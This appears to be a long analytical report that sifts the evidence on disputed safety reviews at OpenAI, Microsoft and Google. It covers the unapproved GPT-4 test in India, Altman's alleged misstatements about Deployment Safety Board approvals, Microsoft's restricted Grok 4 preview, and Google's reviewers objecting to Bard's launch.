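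In 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey about OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises the passage on India. Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 there without approval from the joint safety board, and an independent director of OpenAI learned of it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary, describes the excerpt as drawing on insider accounts. The same reports mention a denial by OpenAI's top lawyer, but it concerns a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, not the India test.

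Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz named people in the story in a New Yorker article in April 2026. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* reproduces a passage in which an employee pulled aside Tasha McCauley, then a director, as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

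Hilton could have meant that Microsoft ignored the requirement for a review, or that OpenAI ignored the breach once people knew about it. The passage makes sense either way.

A month later, Rosie Campbell testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She had joined the company in 2021 and left in 2024, after it disbanded her team, which worked on readiness for very advanced AI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it.

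These accounts are less independent than they appear. McCauley is probably the unnamed director in Hagey's version, since both describe the same scene. If so, the book and the magazine rely on the same witness for it. Kokotajlo, Hilton and Campbell all worked at OpenAI and could have heard about the breach from the same few people. The published reports don't explain how any of the three learned of it. Independent corroboration would have to come from Microsoft.

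### When Microsoft changed its account

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved in the Indian tests. The company later confirmed that it was. Madhyamam reports both statements and places the confirmation after the New Yorker's article. If that timing is right, Microsoft maintained a false denial for almost two years.

That date is doubtful. Madhyamam doesn't quote the confirmation or name the person who gave it, and Hagey's excerpt had treated the use of GPT-4 as fact a year earlier. A company that has misinformed a newspaper would normally correct the record with that newspaper, and fairly soon. More likely, Microsoft reversed its statement to the New York Times in 2024, after that article appeared, and Madhyamam linked the reversal to the wrong publication. This is an inference from the order of events, and an amended copy of the 2024 article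 would settle it.

Without the quotation, it is also unclear how much Microsoft confirmed. In Madhyamam's paraphrase, Microsoft conceded that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, but not that it had needed the DSB's approval or had gone ahead without it.

In Microsoft's February 2023 statement, Roulston's phrase "earlier models" was accurate for the 2020 bot. If Microsoft was also running an early version of GPT-4 in India by late 2022, the phrase was either incomplete or carefully chosen, since a pre-release GPT-4 could also be called an earlier model. Microsoft had a legitimate reason to be vague, because OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4.

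### Four claims and their evidence

The usual summary, that Altman let Microsoft release GPT-4 in India without the required safety approval and hid it from his board, combines at least four claims.

There is strong evidence that Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft reportedly confirmed this after denying it, which a company has little reason to do unless it is true. Campbell also testified to it, and Microsoft had received a new OpenAI model in time for the test. The New Yorker's passage refers to "an early version of ChatGPT", which launched on GPT-3.5, but the magazine may have used the name its readers knew.

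**The test probably needed the DSB's approval.** The rules that Microsoft described in October 2023 covered both a model's first release and its downstream deployment. Putting an unreleased model into a public search engine seems to be both. But the rules required a review only above certain capability thresholds, which Microsoft didn't specify in its statement. Microsoft could also argue that a limited trial is not a release, or that the rules were looser in 2022.

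Farrow and Marantz call the review "required", and Campbell assumed in testimony that it was. David Schizer, a former law school dean and paid expert witness for Musk's side, said that if something needs a safety review, the review needs to happen. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish whether this test needed one.

The evidence that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval is fairly strong, since Campbell testified to it and Hagey's reporting agrees. The accounts differ slightly. Campbell described a deployment before any evaluation by the DSB, while The New Yorker wrote that Microsoft had not completed the review, so one may have begun. In both accounts, Microsoft acted before the board had approved the test. Microsoft has said that it put GPT-4 through the DSB's process, and gives this as an example of the process at work. It doesn't say when the review took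 place, so the review could have come after the test in India and before the February launch. The DSB's records would show which came first.

**The claim that Altman knew and didn't tell the board** has uneven support. There is good evidence that he didn't tell the directors, because McCauley was at the meetings and was in a position to know what he said. The New Yorker's passage includes no response from Altman on this point. His knowledge of the test at the time is mostly an inference. An ordinary employee knew, called it "the breach" and thought a director might have heard of it, so it would be surprising, though possible, if the chief executive hadn't known. Madhyamam writes that Microsoft's deployment was not disclosed to OpenAI's "leadership" at the time. That would be evidence that Altman didn't know if "leadership" meant the executives, but the newspaper may have meant the board.

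Zvi goes further, writing that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test, which would mean that Altman knew about it beforehand and could have prevented it. By contrast, Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft proceeded anyway. That detail also needs a second source, because it closely resembles OpenAI's reported warning about the wider Bing launch, and someone may have confused the two.

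On this evidence, Microsoft probably skipped a review that its agreement with OpenAI required. Altman at least failed to inform his directors, and there is little to show that he did anything worse. Microsoft would therefore be responsible for breaking a joint rule, and Altman for learning of the breach and not telling the board, which deprived it of the chance to act. McCauley told the court that the directors no longer trusted the information reaching them, and TechCrunch describes the Indian deployment as one of the reasons they briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023.

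### A small risk and a bad precedent

Campbell said that the model presented no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Her admission about the risk makes her more credible, because it did not help Musk's side, which was using her evidence against OpenAI.

She argues that people who get into the habit of skipping reviews for harmless models will find it easier to skip one for a dangerous model, and may not recognise the danger in time. It is also easiest to practise the procedure while little is at stake.

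One weakness in Campbell's argument is that the precedent set by a breach depends partly on what happens afterward. Staff learn that the rule is serious if managers investigate, correct the fault and tell the board, but they learn the opposite if nothing happens. The argument therefore requires that OpenAI let the matter go, and there is only weak evidence that it did. McCauley's account suggests so, at least as far as the board was concerned, as does one of the two readings of Hilton's remark. Showing that the Indian test loosened later reviews would require evidence that people involved in those reviews knew about the test and took it as permission.

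A stronger objection to the test doesn't depend on precedent: a review is meant to establish the risk before users are exposed to it, even if whoever approved the test could have guessed correctly that the risk was small. In the autumn of 2022, GPT-4 had not yet had the years of public use that now make it easy to call low-risk. OpenAI's red team was still at work, and Labenz was finding that even a version with safeguards failed to refuse dangerous requests. Nobody has said which safeguards Microsoft had put on the version in India.

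The red teamer Heather Frase argues for testing systems in operation, and a small trial is arguably a good way to do that. The forum complaints tend to support her. A few users in India encountered the same behaviour that embarrassed Microsoft in February, and Scott thought no laboratory could have found it. The trial therefore worked as a safety test up to the point where somebody needed to read the results. A DSB review might have made a difference if the board had required, as a condition of approval, that someone monitor the complaints and report back before the wider launch. That missed opportunity is the most concrete consequence of the missing approval, but it is speculative, because the board might have approved the test without such a condition.

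### Grok 4 on Azure

In August 2025 Microsoft was reportedly much more cautious with Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI. It had been preparing to offer the model through Azure AI Foundry, its service for selling access to AI models. Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, relays a report by The Verge that Microsoft's red team had tested Grok 4 throughout July and that one source called some of the early results "very ugly". Microsoft planned to offer the model only in a private preview, to a limited number of Azure customers.

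This looks like a review that restricted a launch. Microsoft had added R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, unusually quickly that year and had pushed to have Grok 3 ready for its May conference. It slowed down with Grok 4 after its testers reported problems. In its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft says it applied a consistent approach to risk across its releases, through review before deployment and red teaming. A consistent process can still produce a quick launch for one model and a slow one for another if the findings differ.

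Microsoft had reason to hesitate apart from the red team's results. Days before Musk introduced Grok 4 in July, the Grok chatbot had posted praise of Hitler on X, which reportedly caused considerable concern inside Microsoft. A company that sells to large businesses might have restricted the model because of the headlines alone. The description of the red team's results comes from one anonymous source, and Microsoft declined to give a statement from a named spokesperson.

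Microsoft also had less to lose by restricting Grok 4 than it would have had by delaying GPT-4 in 2022. Azure customers had plenty of other models to choose from, including OpenAI's, so the company could offer Grok 4 to only a few of them and lose little. When it tested GPT-4 in India, it was preparing to build its search engine around the model to compete with Google.

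## Disputed safety approvals for GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo

Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India was one of three disputes over approval by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). The other two concern what Sam Altman told people at OpenAI. In December 2022 he reportedly assured the company's directors that the DSB had approved three contested features of GPT-4, when it had approved only one. In 2023 he reportedly told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had excused a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, from DSB review. Altman is accused of misreporting a review in both cases. A message written at the time supports Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo, but the account of the three features seems to depend mostly on former directors' memories.

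### Three features of GPT-4

Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist, had joined OpenAI's board in 2021. According to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker article, Altman told the directors at the December meeting that a safety panel had approved various features in the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the two most controversial features had not been approved. One would let users fine-tune the model, and the other would deploy it as a personal assistant.

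In Keach Hagey's account, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board that the joint committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. This is consistent with the New Yorker's account of two unapproved features. Neither account names the approved feature.

A safety board might well hesitate over the other two features. A customer who fine-tunes a model trains it further on their own examples, perhaps to make it write in a law firm's style. That training could also weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests, on purpose or by accident. The Alignment Research Center had not been able to fine-tune GPT-4, so it could not show what a customer might get out of the model this way.

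The accounts contain less detail about the personal assistant. Presumably it would have acted for its user, for example by sending messages or making bookings, so a mistake in the model's text would have led to a wrong action.

Both accounts paraphrase Altman without giving his exact words. He might have said that the DSB had approved GPT-4 in general, or that he expected it to approve the features soon, and a director could have taken either statement to mean that the features were already approved. Zvi writes that Altman claimed it "explicitly", but he is summarising Hagey and was not present. Sue Yoon, a former board member, gave the New Yorker a different explanation for Altman's behaviour in general. She thought he could convince himself of the shifting realities of his sales pitches, and was not a "Machiavellian villain". If she is right, he could have believed something false that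 he told the directors about the features.

Whether Altman was lying or thinking wishfully matters less to a director than to someone judging his character. Either way, the directors would have left the meeting believing that the DSB had cleared the two features with the most open questions, and Toner learned otherwise only because she asked for documents. In a May 2024 interview reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, she said that Altman had often given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well those processes were working.

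Toner is probably the source, directly or through fellow directors, of both published versions. Tasha McCauley, another director, attended the meeting and could confirm what Altman said there, but the best evidence would be the documents Toner obtained. Farrow and Marantz include Altman's denials, or his statements that he doesn't remember, with many of the accusations in their article, but they include no reply to this one.

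Neither version says that OpenAI released either feature before the DSB approved it. Toner's discovery therefore shows that the directors had received false information about the review, but not that anyone skipped it. The DSB may have later reviewed both features as usual.

### What Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023 as a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer texts. While the company was preparing it, Altman and Murati discussed whether it needed to go through the DSB.

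Murati described the conversation in her deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to The Verge's report of 6 May 2026, a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department's decision, and she answered "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

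The New Yorker had published Kwon's side a month earlier. When Murati asked him over Slack, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". This message is the best single piece of evidence in either dispute, because Kwon wrote it before Altman's dismissal and the lawsuit, had no evident reason to make Altman look dishonest, and is still an executive at OpenAI.

The message shows that Kwon did not think he had given Altman this advice, but it does not explain why Altman said he had. The phrase "got that impression" suggests that Kwon suspected a misunderstanding. The accounts also differ on whom Altman cited. In the New Yorker's account he cited Kwon, whose reply directly contradicts that. In The Verge's report of the testimony he cited the legal department, so another lawyer could have told him. OpenAI's lawyer may have had this in mind when she asked another witness, Ilya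 Sutskever, whether he was sure that Kwon had been general counsel at the time, which Sutskever did not remember.

Murati's "No" has a similar limit, because she could only infer whether Altman knew that the statement was false.

She presented the incident as a failure of management, testifying that her criticism was "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to lead with clarity and not undermine her in a hard job. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, a report carried by Khaleej Times, quotes her as saying she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". In the reported parts of her testimony, she does not call GPT-4 Turbo dangerous.

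An OpenAI representative told the New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal", but did not say that Kwon or one of his colleagues had advised that no review was necessary. That would have been easy to check because Kwon still worked at OpenAI, so the company's choice to play the matter down modestly supports Murati's version.

### One witness behind many accounts

The GPT-4 Turbo story appeared in at least half a dozen places between 2023 and 2026, and most of those accounts trace to Murati.

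The earliest known written version is a memo by Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. In the autumn of 2023, he and the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were discussing Altman's conduct. One or all of the directors asked him for supporting screenshots, and he thought it was most likely D'Angelo. Sutskever produced 52 pages and sent them as a disappearing message because he worried about a leak. He kept the memo from Altman, who he believed would find a way to end the discussions. On the opening page, Sutskever accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and one section is titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

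Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then asked him about that section. He agreed that all the screenshots in it had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time, but now realised his knowledge was second-hand. He said he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

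These answers weaken the memo as evidence, but they are not a retraction. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no. Sutskever had reasons to help OpenAI, since he still had a financial stake in the company, which had risen in value since he left, and he believed it was probably paying for his lawyers. But he had also considered removing Altman for at least a year before it happened, so he was not neutral when he collected examples for the memo. His admission that he never asked Kwon is believable despite these conflicting interests, because Kwon could contradict him.

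The later accounts add little to the number of witnesses:

- **Hagey's excerpt (2025)** draws on the same material. According to Zvi's summary, Sutskever had collected dozens of examples of Altman's alleged lies and other misconduct, largely backed by screenshots from Murati's Slack.
- **The New Yorker article (April 2026)** relies on Sutskever's memos for this story. It adds the wording of Kwon's reply and OpenAI's comment.
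- **Murati's deposition** puts her account under oath, but she is the same witness on whom Sutskever relied.
- **Press reports of the deposition**, including those by The Verge, Shopifreaks and Maggie Harrison Dupré, repeat what Murati said.

The independent corroboration is therefore Kwon's message and the fact that OpenAI did not dispute it. The message probably reached reporters through Murati's screenshots, but Kwon wrote it unless someone forged it, and OpenAI's representative did not suggest to the New Yorker that anyone had. Testimony from Kwon about what he had told Altman would add much more than another article about Murati.

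Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people with first-hand knowledge of how Altman does business, and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times. They read Sutskever's memos and over 200 pages of documents connected to Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. They describe Sutskever's material as about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents with explanatory text, including images taken with a phone, apparently so that company devices would not record the copying. The total is higher than 52 pages probably because Sutskever wrote a separate memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

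Those documents come from people who had turned against Altman, and many of the people interviewed are anonymous. The reporters write that neither collection contains "a smoking gun", and that many of the incidents might be shrugged off on their own. Their case against Altman rests on the incidents taken together. That may be a sensible way to judge whether to trust a chief executive, but it cannot fill a gap in the evidence about any single incident. Ten other misleading statements would make it more likely that Altman misled Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, but we still wouldn't know what Kwon had said to him.

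Reports of the trial also contain errors. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* and the same report in Khaleej Times quote Murati as saying that Altman was "creating chaos". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* applies the same words to Musk. Bloomberg probably made a mistake, since Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018 and Murati's complaints were about working under Altman. If a news agency can misapply such a prominent phrase, a single paraphrase about which model went through which review is weak evidence.

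### Whether the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo

A false claim that a model needs no review doesn't show that the model launched without one, but people who retell the story often draw that conclusion without further evidence. Zvi, for example, writes that "the decision not to go through the safety board here was not crazy", which assumes that OpenAI made such a decision and carried it out. The New Yorker reports only what Altman told Murati and what Kwon replied. Sutskever, whose memo made the accusation, didn't know whether a review had taken place.

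After Kwon's reply, Murati knew that the general counsel did not recognise the advice, and as chief technology officer she was well placed to insist on a review. If she did, and the DSB examined the model before its release, Altman's statement had no effect on the launch, and the review took place because Murati had checked what Altman told her. If nobody sent the model to the DSB, or the DSB saw it only after the release, OpenAI skipped a review that Murati had reason to think was necessary. The DSB's records should show which happened. Microsoft also sat on the board and presumably has copies.

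This dispute is separate from Microsoft's test in India, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve the DSB, a version of GPT-4 and a missing approval. Microsoft's test took place about a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, so any account that places GPT-4 Turbo in that test has mixed up the two cases.

There was a reasonable case for exempting GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI had spent months testing GPT-4, and the public had been using it since March. A cheaper version with similar abilities might have raised few new questions, and a second full review would have taken time that reviewers could have spent on something more novel. This is presumably why Zvi calls the decision "not crazy".

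The first argument against an exemption is that GPT-4 Turbo could handle much longer texts than GPT-4, an ability that could matter for tasks such as running autonomously. Reasonable people could also disagree about whether a new version of an old model counted as a first release, which could trigger a review under the DSB's rules.

Altman could have argued openly that GPT-4 Turbo should be exempt from review, and Murati or the DSB could have responded. If he instead cited legal advice that nobody had given, he presented the question as already settled by lawyers, whose judgment Murati would normally accept. The false statement would therefore matter even if the model did not need review.

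### The parties in *Musk v. Altman*

Most of the sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying that mission. The trial began in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California. Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. Bloomberg put his claim for damages at tens of billions of dollars, while The Standard put it at $150 billion. According to Fortune (2026), the money was to fund OpenAI's charitable arm.

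Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX and stood to gain if the court hampered OpenAI. OpenAI argued that this was the main purpose of the suit. Altman testified that Musk had sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Because Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original concern for safety, his lawyers had a strong incentive to choose the incidents that made Altman look worst on safety, and OpenAI's lawyers to present those incidents as office politics.

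The witnesses also had interests at stake. Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, both of which compete with OpenAI for researchers and investment. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats after dismissing Altman and had reason to defend that decision.

Murati had supplied material against Altman, served as interim chief executive when the board removed him, and then signed the employees' letter demanding his return. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, wrote that her documents "mostly confuse her own story". According to a summary of Field's article, she was in contact with Altman about a possible return while privately supporting the decision to remove him. This is a good reason to be careful with her account of that week, but it matters less for the exchange about GPT-4 Turbo, where her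 account matches a message Kwon wrote. Murati told the New Yorker that everything she had shared with the board was accurate.

Musk's lawyers cross-examined Altman about the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner as part of a wider attack on his credibility. Responding to such criticism in general, he told the New Yorker that he has tended "to be too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. A person who avoids conflict might well tell Murati that the lawyers had already decided rather than argue with her about the DSB. But Altman's answer neither confirms nor denies that he misreported the legal advice, and it doesn't address the three features.

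In its closing argument, OpenAI said that no evidence showed Musk had restricted his donations or that its leaders had promised to keep the business a nonprofit. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued again that even OpenAI's own board had not trusted Altman. The jurors could believe everything Murati said about GPT-4 Turbo and still find that Musk's donations were unrestricted, or disbelieve her and find for Musk on other evidence. The safety approvals were evidence about Altman's honesty, so a verdict for either side would not establish what the DSB had approved or whether it had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo.

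### Altman's dismissal in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, eleven days after the company announced GPT-4 Turbo. The board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" but gave no examples. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

Three weeks later Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. When Toner criticised Altman in 2024, OpenAI responded by citing an independent review, which had found that the board's decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", as quoted in Fortune (2024). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, made the same argument in The Economist. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board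 Members*, they said the review rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman.

The disputed approvals could still have been among the board's reasons. A director can believe that GPT-4 was safe enough to sell and still object to being told that the DSB had approved features it hadn't. Her complaint would then be about candour, even though the subject was a safety review. OpenAI's statement responds to the charge that the directors panicked over a dangerous product, which Toner had already disclaimed, but doesn't address her complaint that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

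The disputed approvals were only some of many complaints about Altman. Zvi, drawing on Hagey, also mentions that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its launch or about his ownership of OpenAI's investment fund, and that he had promised two researchers control of the same work. Altman also allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, though McCauley had said no such thing. Zvi considers this sufficient grounds for dismissal by itself. TechCrunch adds that Sutskever and Murati had complained about Altman's management before he was fired. Toner said that by October the directors were seriously discussing whether to fire him.

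The two episodes probably influenced the board's decision differently. Toner had discovered the problem with the three features herself, nearly a year earlier. According to the summary of Field's article, Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever supplied the documentation behind the board's decision, which would include the section on GPT-4 Turbo. They are presumably also the two executives who, as Silicon UK reports from her 2024 interview, gave the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative". The New Yorker writes that Toner and McCauley read Sutskever's memos as confirmation of what they already believed. To Toner, a claim that Altman had misstated a lawyer's view of the DSB would have looked like a repeat of what he had told her about GPT-4. The claim may have made her more certain, but the board had so many other complaints that it would quite likely have acted anyway.

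The directors seem to have checked this second story less carefully than Toner had checked the first. Sutskever's memo suggested people they might talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had done so and recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing them. In his deposition he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. The directors might have learned from a short conversation with Kwon what he had said to Altman and whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone to the DSB. But talking to Kwon would have risked alerting Altman, and the directors believed they had to surprise him. According to Toner, they expected him to do everything in his power to stop them if he found out.

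The independent review could later have settled these questions. The departing directors had agreed to leave only if there was an inquiry, and OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board after close conversations with Altman, oversaw the work. McCauley testified that she had earlier had concerns about Taylor's deference to Altman. Six people close to the inquiry told the New Yorker that it seemed designed to limit transparency. One employee said the investigators had wanted to know about the days around Altman's dismissal, not the history of his integrity. Taylor called the review "thorough and independent", and some of the lawyers involved said it had followed the facts wherever they led.

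In March 2024 OpenAI cleared Altman to continue as chief executive and published a statement of about 800 words acknowledging a "breakdown in trust". According to people involved, WilmerHale gave its findings to Taylor and Summers orally and never wrote a report. If its lawyers examined the DSB's records, they did not publicly say which GPT-4 features the DSB had approved by December 2022 or whether it had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo.

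## Google's launch of Bard and the reviewers' objections

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Earlier that month, two of Google's own reviewers had reportedly recommended blocking the release. Jen Gennai, who ran their team, changed their evaluation and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch. Gennai acknowledges making changes but disputes how they have been characterized. Critics say managers brushed the review aside. Google presents the review as a success, saying its internal debates were the reason Bard came out as a limited experiment.

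### The "code red" after ChatGPT

Google had been cautious about chatbots for years. In 2020 it announced one called Meena but judged it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to the New York Times for a report that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Executives repeatedly turned down two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who pressed for a public demonstration of their chatbot, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

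That caution weakened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red". The Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, according to an earlier Times report carried by Deccan Herald. Gennai attended a meeting at which Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the council to fast-track AI projects. In a recording the Times reviewed, she recounted his message to her staff as "This is the company priority". She also said some of the executives had insisted on maintaining safety standards.

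Google also set up a faster review process called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. According to a slide presentation described by Khaleej Times, the company planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to let development teams conduct some reviews themselves.

Gennai had co-written Google's AI Principles, its published rules for responsible AI, and founded the Responsible Innovation team that applied them, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. In December she told that team that compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and she said that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Child safety would still need 100%. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees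 Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal, reported the remarks. Gennai was therefore prepared to relax Google's fairness standard before her team evaluated Bard, although the later objections to Bard were mainly about false and dangerous answers, not bias.

### What Google's employees thought of Bard

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing, and at first gave it only to "trusted testers". A promotional video contained a factual error, and Google's shares fell, as described in Shacknews' *Google workers blame CEO Sundar Pichai for rocky launch of AI chatbot*. Pichai then asked employees to spend two to four hours testing Bard, according to CMSWire.

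One Google employee called Bard "a pathological liar", according to screenshots cited by Bloomberg. Another wrote that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash, and a third that its scuba-diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

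These comments are good evidence that many people at Google knew about the problem, but they don't show how often Bard gave dangerous advice. Pichai later told staff that 80,000 of them had helped test Bard, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2023). With that many testers, somebody would have seen an alarming answer even if Bard rarely gave one. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

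### The evaluation and Gennai's changes

The Times reported in early April that two reviewers on Gennai's team had submitted a risk evaluation of Bard in March. They recommended blocking its imminent release because they thought it was not ready, despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process said Gennai removed this recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

About two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Gennai had "overruled" an evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg didn't mention any alteration of the document.

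Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

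The reviewers almost certainly advised against the launch, since Gennai would have had little reason to say that such advice was outside their role if they hadn't given it. Her reply leaves open whether she deleted the recommendation, and a manager who thought it didn't belong in the document might well have done so.

The two descriptions of Gennai's other changes are compatible. Suppose the reviewers had listed six harms and called four of them severe. If she added two more and downgraded the four to moderate, she would have added risks, as she says, and played down the severity of others, as the Times's sources say. "Corrected inaccurate assumptions" could describe the downgrade, and she may have been right to make it.

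The accounts differ more on who made the decision. Bloomberg's "overruled" suggests that Gennai made it, while she says that she passed it upward. She was entitled to disagree with her staff, and Google's leaders were entitled to launch against the reviewers' advice, but it matters whether the leaders knew about that advice. If they did, they overruled the reviewers. If Gennai had removed the recommendation and nobody told them about it, they approved the launch without knowing that the reviewers wanted to stop it. The review would then have been misreported, which is arguably a worse failure than overruling it, because leaders cannot weigh an objection they haven't heard. They could have learned of it another way, and they could hardly have missed the general discontent, but neither newspaper reports what they had been told.

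Gennai's defence also depends on a rule that reviewers do not advise on whether to launch an experiment. Google's published descriptions of its reviews give this only limited support. Its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) says that the company reviews "all generative AI projects". It also describes Universal Dubbing, a service that alters a speaker's lips to match a translated soundtrack, which reviewers "approved" for research and educational use. Reviewers could evidently decide whether at least one restricted, early project went ahead. But two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in areas such as Google Cloud and sensitive topics. If so, the review of Bard may have been purely advisory, and the rule Gennai describes may have been an unwritten custom.

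### Did the objections lead to the restrictions?

Google's strongest argument is that the launch was restricted. Its launch announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), called Bard "an early experiment". People in the United States and Britain had to sign up for access. Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, displayed a warning that Bard would not always be right, and added a button for checking answers with its search engine. Pichai warned employees that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023).

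The Times paraphrased Google as saying that it had released Bard as a limited experiment "because of those debates". The order of events makes it unlikely that the reviewers' March evaluation led to those limits, although Google's statement could be read to mean that the reviewers failed to stop the launch but persuaded the company to limit it.

The experiment label came before the reviewers' objections. By December, according to Bloomberg's sources, Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them experiments. Gennai's defence, that the reviewers were not supposed to advise on the launch because Bard was an experiment, suggests that it was already one when they wrote. Google had also limited access since February, when only trusted testers could use Bard.

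Google also had commercial reasons for the limits. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Google had more to lose than its rivals from a misbehaving chatbot, because billions of people relied on its search engine and a backlash could hurt its advertising business. Microsoft had already capped exchanges on Bing, so Google could have adopted a similar cap without its reviewers suggesting it.

The reviewers are more likely to have influenced a less conspicuous safeguard, the restriction on Bard's use of "I" statements. Gennai's team had already documented a concern that chatbots could hurt users who became emotionally attached to them. In *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google*, submitted to a US Senate forum, Doshi (2023) explained that Google added the restriction after testers looked for answers in which Bard seemed like a person. Doshi credits the testing and doesn't mention Gennai's team,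 so the connection is only plausible. Any influence would also have come from the team's earlier work, not the March evaluation.

Google could have meant this longer history when it referred to "those debates". Years of argument over chatbots may well have made the company launch Bard more carefully. If so, its safety staff influenced the launch, but that wouldn't show that anyone acted on the two reviewers' advice. There is also no sign that the advice delayed the launch, which came six weeks after the announcement.

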